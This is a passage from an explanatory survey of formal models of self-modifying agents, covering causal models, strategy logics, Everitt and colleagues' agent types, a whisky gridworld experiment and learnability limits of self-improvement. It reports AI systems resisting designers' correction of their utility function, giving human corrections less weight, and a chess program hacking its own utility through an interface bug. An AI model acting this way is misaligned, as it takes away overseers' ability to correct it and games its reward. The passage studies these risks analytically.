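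The regress therefore ends, so the argument rules out only causal models that treat a policy as a single undated mechanism, not all causal models of self-modifying agents. It also shows that the more self-modification a model allows, the less informative its fixed part becomes. "The computer runs whatever program is stored" is true of every program, so it supports almost no claims about what a particular agent can ensure. Those claims require knowing which programs the agent could reach from its current one, and an analyst may have no way to find out.

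### Loops, binding strategies and changing models

An alternative to unrolling is to keep one undated policy variable and allow a loop from the policy to the act and back. But equations with a loop may have no solution or more than one.

Suppose the mouse's planner always replaces itself with the fixed rule, and the fixed rule never replaces anything. Let P be 1 if the mouse has the fixed rule and 0 if it has the planner, and let R be 1 if the mouse's policy replaces itself and 0 if it doesn't. Only the planner replaces itself, so R = not-P. Replacement installs the fixed rule, so P = R. No values satisfy both equations, even though the story is possible. Using separate variables for each time step removes the contradiction. The mouse starts with the planner (P₁ = 0), which replaces itself (R₁ = 1), and then has the fixed rule (P₂ = 1), which stays in place (R₂ = 0).

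Now suppose that the planner doesn't rewrite itself and the fixed rule keeps reinstalling itself, so that R = P. Both P = R = 0 and P = R = 1 are solutions, so the equations don't determine which policy the mouse has. In the unrolled model, the mouse's starting policy determines this.

Kenton and colleagues allow loops between mechanism variables, where several solutions can correspond to several equilibria of a game, but their formal definitions assume exactly one solution. They also report White and Chalak's objection that without a unique solution, the effect of an intervention is not well defined. Loops suit agents that have finished adjusting to one another, but they are a poor fit for an agent whose policy changes over time.

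The logic of strategies offers a different way to represent lasting commitments. In Alur and colleagues' logic, strategies are revocable. For example, in the claim that the mouse can ensure that, at the next step, it will be able to ensure that it goes left, the mouse can choose a new strategy at the second "able to ensure", regardless of its original plan. Variants of the logic make strategies irrevocable, so later claims about an agent's abilities assume that it keeps following its first strategy.

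Assuming that strategies are revocable gives the wrong answer for a mouse that has deleted its planner, unless the states record the deletion. Assuming that they are irrevocable gives the wrong answer for a mouse that keeps its planner and merely intends to go right, because it implies that the mouse can no longer go left. Recording the stored policy in each state and keeping strategies revocable handles both cases.

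In a framework by Gladyshev and colleagues (2023), the causal model can change. As Kerkhove and colleagues describe it, each state of the game is a causal model, whereas the states in their own translation record the values of variables. Gladyshev's framework could easily accommodate self-modification. If an agent replaced its planner with a fixed rule, the game would move from a state whose equations include the planner to one whose equations include the rule, and causal claims would hold as usual within each state.

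The transition function that determines which causal model comes next must still stay fixed, like the update rule in an unrolled model. Kerkhove and colleagues add that Gladyshev and colleagues don't examine how causes in the original model relate to strategies in the game, so their construction includes no theorem connecting the two.

### How an agent values its future policy

Whether an agent that can rewrite itself would do so depends on how it evaluates the result. Everitt and colleagues compare three types of agent, all of which can modify themselves in any available way at any time. The types differ in which utility function they use to evaluate the future and which policy they expect to follow.

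| Type of agent | Judges the future by | Expects its later acts to come from | Attitude to self-modification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | Its future utility function | Its current or future policy | Seeks it |
| Ignorant | Its current utility function | Its current policy | Indifferent |
| Realistic | Its current utility function | Its future policy | Avoids harmful changes |

A hedonistic agent does best by adopting a utility function that gives everything the highest possible score. Everitt and colleagues describe a chess program that discovers a bug in its text interface and uses it to set its utility permanently to 1, which leaves it no reason to win at chess. If utilities range from 0 to 1 and each step counts for γ times as much as the one before, the program's total is 1/(1 − γ), the maximum.

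An ignorant agent doesn't realise that changing its policy will change its behaviour. If planning is again free and the odds switch with probability s, an ignorant mouse expects a 0.70 chance of cheese whether or not it replaces its planner, because it assumes that the planner will make the second choice in either case. It might therefore replace the planner for no reason. A realistic mouse expects a 0.70 chance if it keeps the planner and 0.70 − 0.40s if it replaces it, so it keeps the planner.

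The main theorem is that if a realistic agent starts with an optimal policy, every policy it later adopts will also choose optimally by its original utility function, in every situation that actually arises. The proof works one step at a time. The agent gives every possible observation a probability above zero, so adopting a policy that would act badly after some observation lowers expected utility. An agent following an optimal policy would therefore not adopt such a policy.

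*Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) contains an earlier version of this result. It proves that agents won't modify themselves if they would do so only when it strictly increases value. Everitt and colleagues' theorem covers agents that break ties in any way.

The theorem's guarantee covers only situations that the agent thinks could happen. A mouse that was certain the odds would never switch would see no harm in discarding its planner, and would be unable to adapt if they did. The theorem also assumes that neither utility nor observations depend on which policy the agent has stored, so it does not cover cases where planning itself lowers utility. In those cases, a mouse may knowingly give up an ability and be right to do so by its own standards.

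Keeping the original utility function isn't always desirable. Everitt and colleagues warn that a realistic agent will resist designers who want to correct a badly chosen utility function. If the designers meant it to learn better values over time, it may modify itself to stop learning them. It may also stop exploring, since trying unfamiliar actions usually lowers expected utility.

### Learning to avoid self-damage

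Experiments can show whether a real learning system resembles the ignorant or the realistic type. Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, trained programs to reach a goal on a grid with a bottle of whisky on the way. Drinking it earned a small reward, but afterwards random moves often replaced the program's chosen moves, which made the goal harder to reach.

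Q-learning learned to drink the whisky, even though drinking altered its later actions. It values each situation as if it will take the best action there, which is no longer true after it drinks. Langlois and Everitt prove that Q-learning converges to the policy that would be best if nothing ever altered its actions, provided it keeps trying every action in every situation. A method that compared whole policies by their total reward learned to avoid the whisky, because the altered actions lowered that total.

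The difference comes partly from the data the experimenters gave Q-learning, which recorded the action the program had performed. If they had instead given it the action the program had chosen, the stumbling would have appeared to be part of how the world responds to choices, and Q-learning would have learned to stay sober. Unrolling a causal model similarly represents damage to the agent as a change in a variable that the agent's actions affect.

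### When an agent rewrites how it learns

An agent can also rewrite the parts of itself that learn. In *On the Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents*, Wang, Dorchen and Jin (2025) ask when an agent that does this can still learn from examples. They call a class of rules learnable if some number of examples is enough to bring the learner close to the best rule in the class, whatever process generates the examples.

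The answer depends on the VC dimension, a measure of flexibility. The VC dimension of a class of yes-or-no rules is the size of the largest set of examples that the class can label in every possible way. For example, rules that classify points on a line by the sign of a polynomial of degree d or less have VC dimension d + 1. With 20 distinct points, polynomials of degree 19 or less can match any labels, including the results of 20 coin tosses, so a perfect match is no evidence that the learner has found a real pattern.

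Wang and colleagues prove that self-modification preserves learnability if and only if the set of all rules the agent could reach has a finite VC dimension. Limiting the VC dimension of each version of the agent separately is not enough. For example, an agent that can store only one rule at a time always has a VC dimension of 0, but if it can rewrite that rule into any other, the set of rules it can reach has infinite VC dimension.

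This is a classical theorem of learning theory applied to a new object, the set of rules an agent can reach. An analyst also needs to know that set to say what a self-modifying agent can do.

The paper also proves that an agent can destroy its own learnability through a series of changes that each increase its utility. The proof assumes that the agent's utility function includes a bonus for flexibility and that changes that increase flexibility are always available. Wang and colleagues argue that agents without such a bonus can also lose learnability if nothing limits their flexibility, but their argument doesn't show how often this would happen.

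This doesn't contradict the theorem about realistic agents. A realistic agent considers the whole future, while the agents in this proof accept any change that provably increases their immediate utility on the evidence they have.

As a safeguard, Wang and colleagues propose accepting a change only if the new version does better on separate data by a set margin and its rules belong to a class whose VC dimension is within a limit fixed in advance. With high probability, every accepted change then reduces the true error rate by at least a chosen amount τ. If the error rate starts at 30 percent, the best achievable rate is 10 percent and τ is 2 percentage points, the agent can make at most ten changes.

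The safeguard works only if the agent can't rewrite the tests. Wang and colleagues suggest making the tests unchangeable, enforcing them from outside, or requiring every change to them to preserve the same limit. They say they have not fully solved the problem. Storing the whole program in one variable was enough to describe an agent that rewrites its own update rule, but it doesn't guarantee how that agent will behave.

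All these guarantees assume that the examples are independent and come from a fixed source, so they don't cover agents whose actions affect what they see next, as most agents' actions do. The guarantees also describe the worst case, and Wang and colleagues acknowledge that modern neural networks often learn far better than such results suggest.

*Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One* (Wang, Dorchen and Jin, 2026) argues more broadly that testing an agent's present behaviour can't show whether people will still be able to correct it after it has modified itself. For example, an agent that learns from both task rewards and human corrections might gradually give the corrections less weight. It would still perform well, but each correction would change it less.

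The two-step mouse example supports this argument. While the cheese is usually on the right, a mouse with a planner behaves identically to one with the fixed rule, so watching them would not reveal which could still adapt. To find out, an experimenter would have to change the odds and let the mouse know.

Wang and colleagues also suggest that agents pursuing almost any goal may have a reason to become harder to correct, because corrections can interfere with the goal. They present this as a hypothesis, and their 2025 theorem offers it little support because it is about agents that become too flexible, while an agent that ignores corrections has become too rigid. A mouse that can only go right is perfectly learnable in the theorem's sense, because its only remaining rule is always the best in its class.
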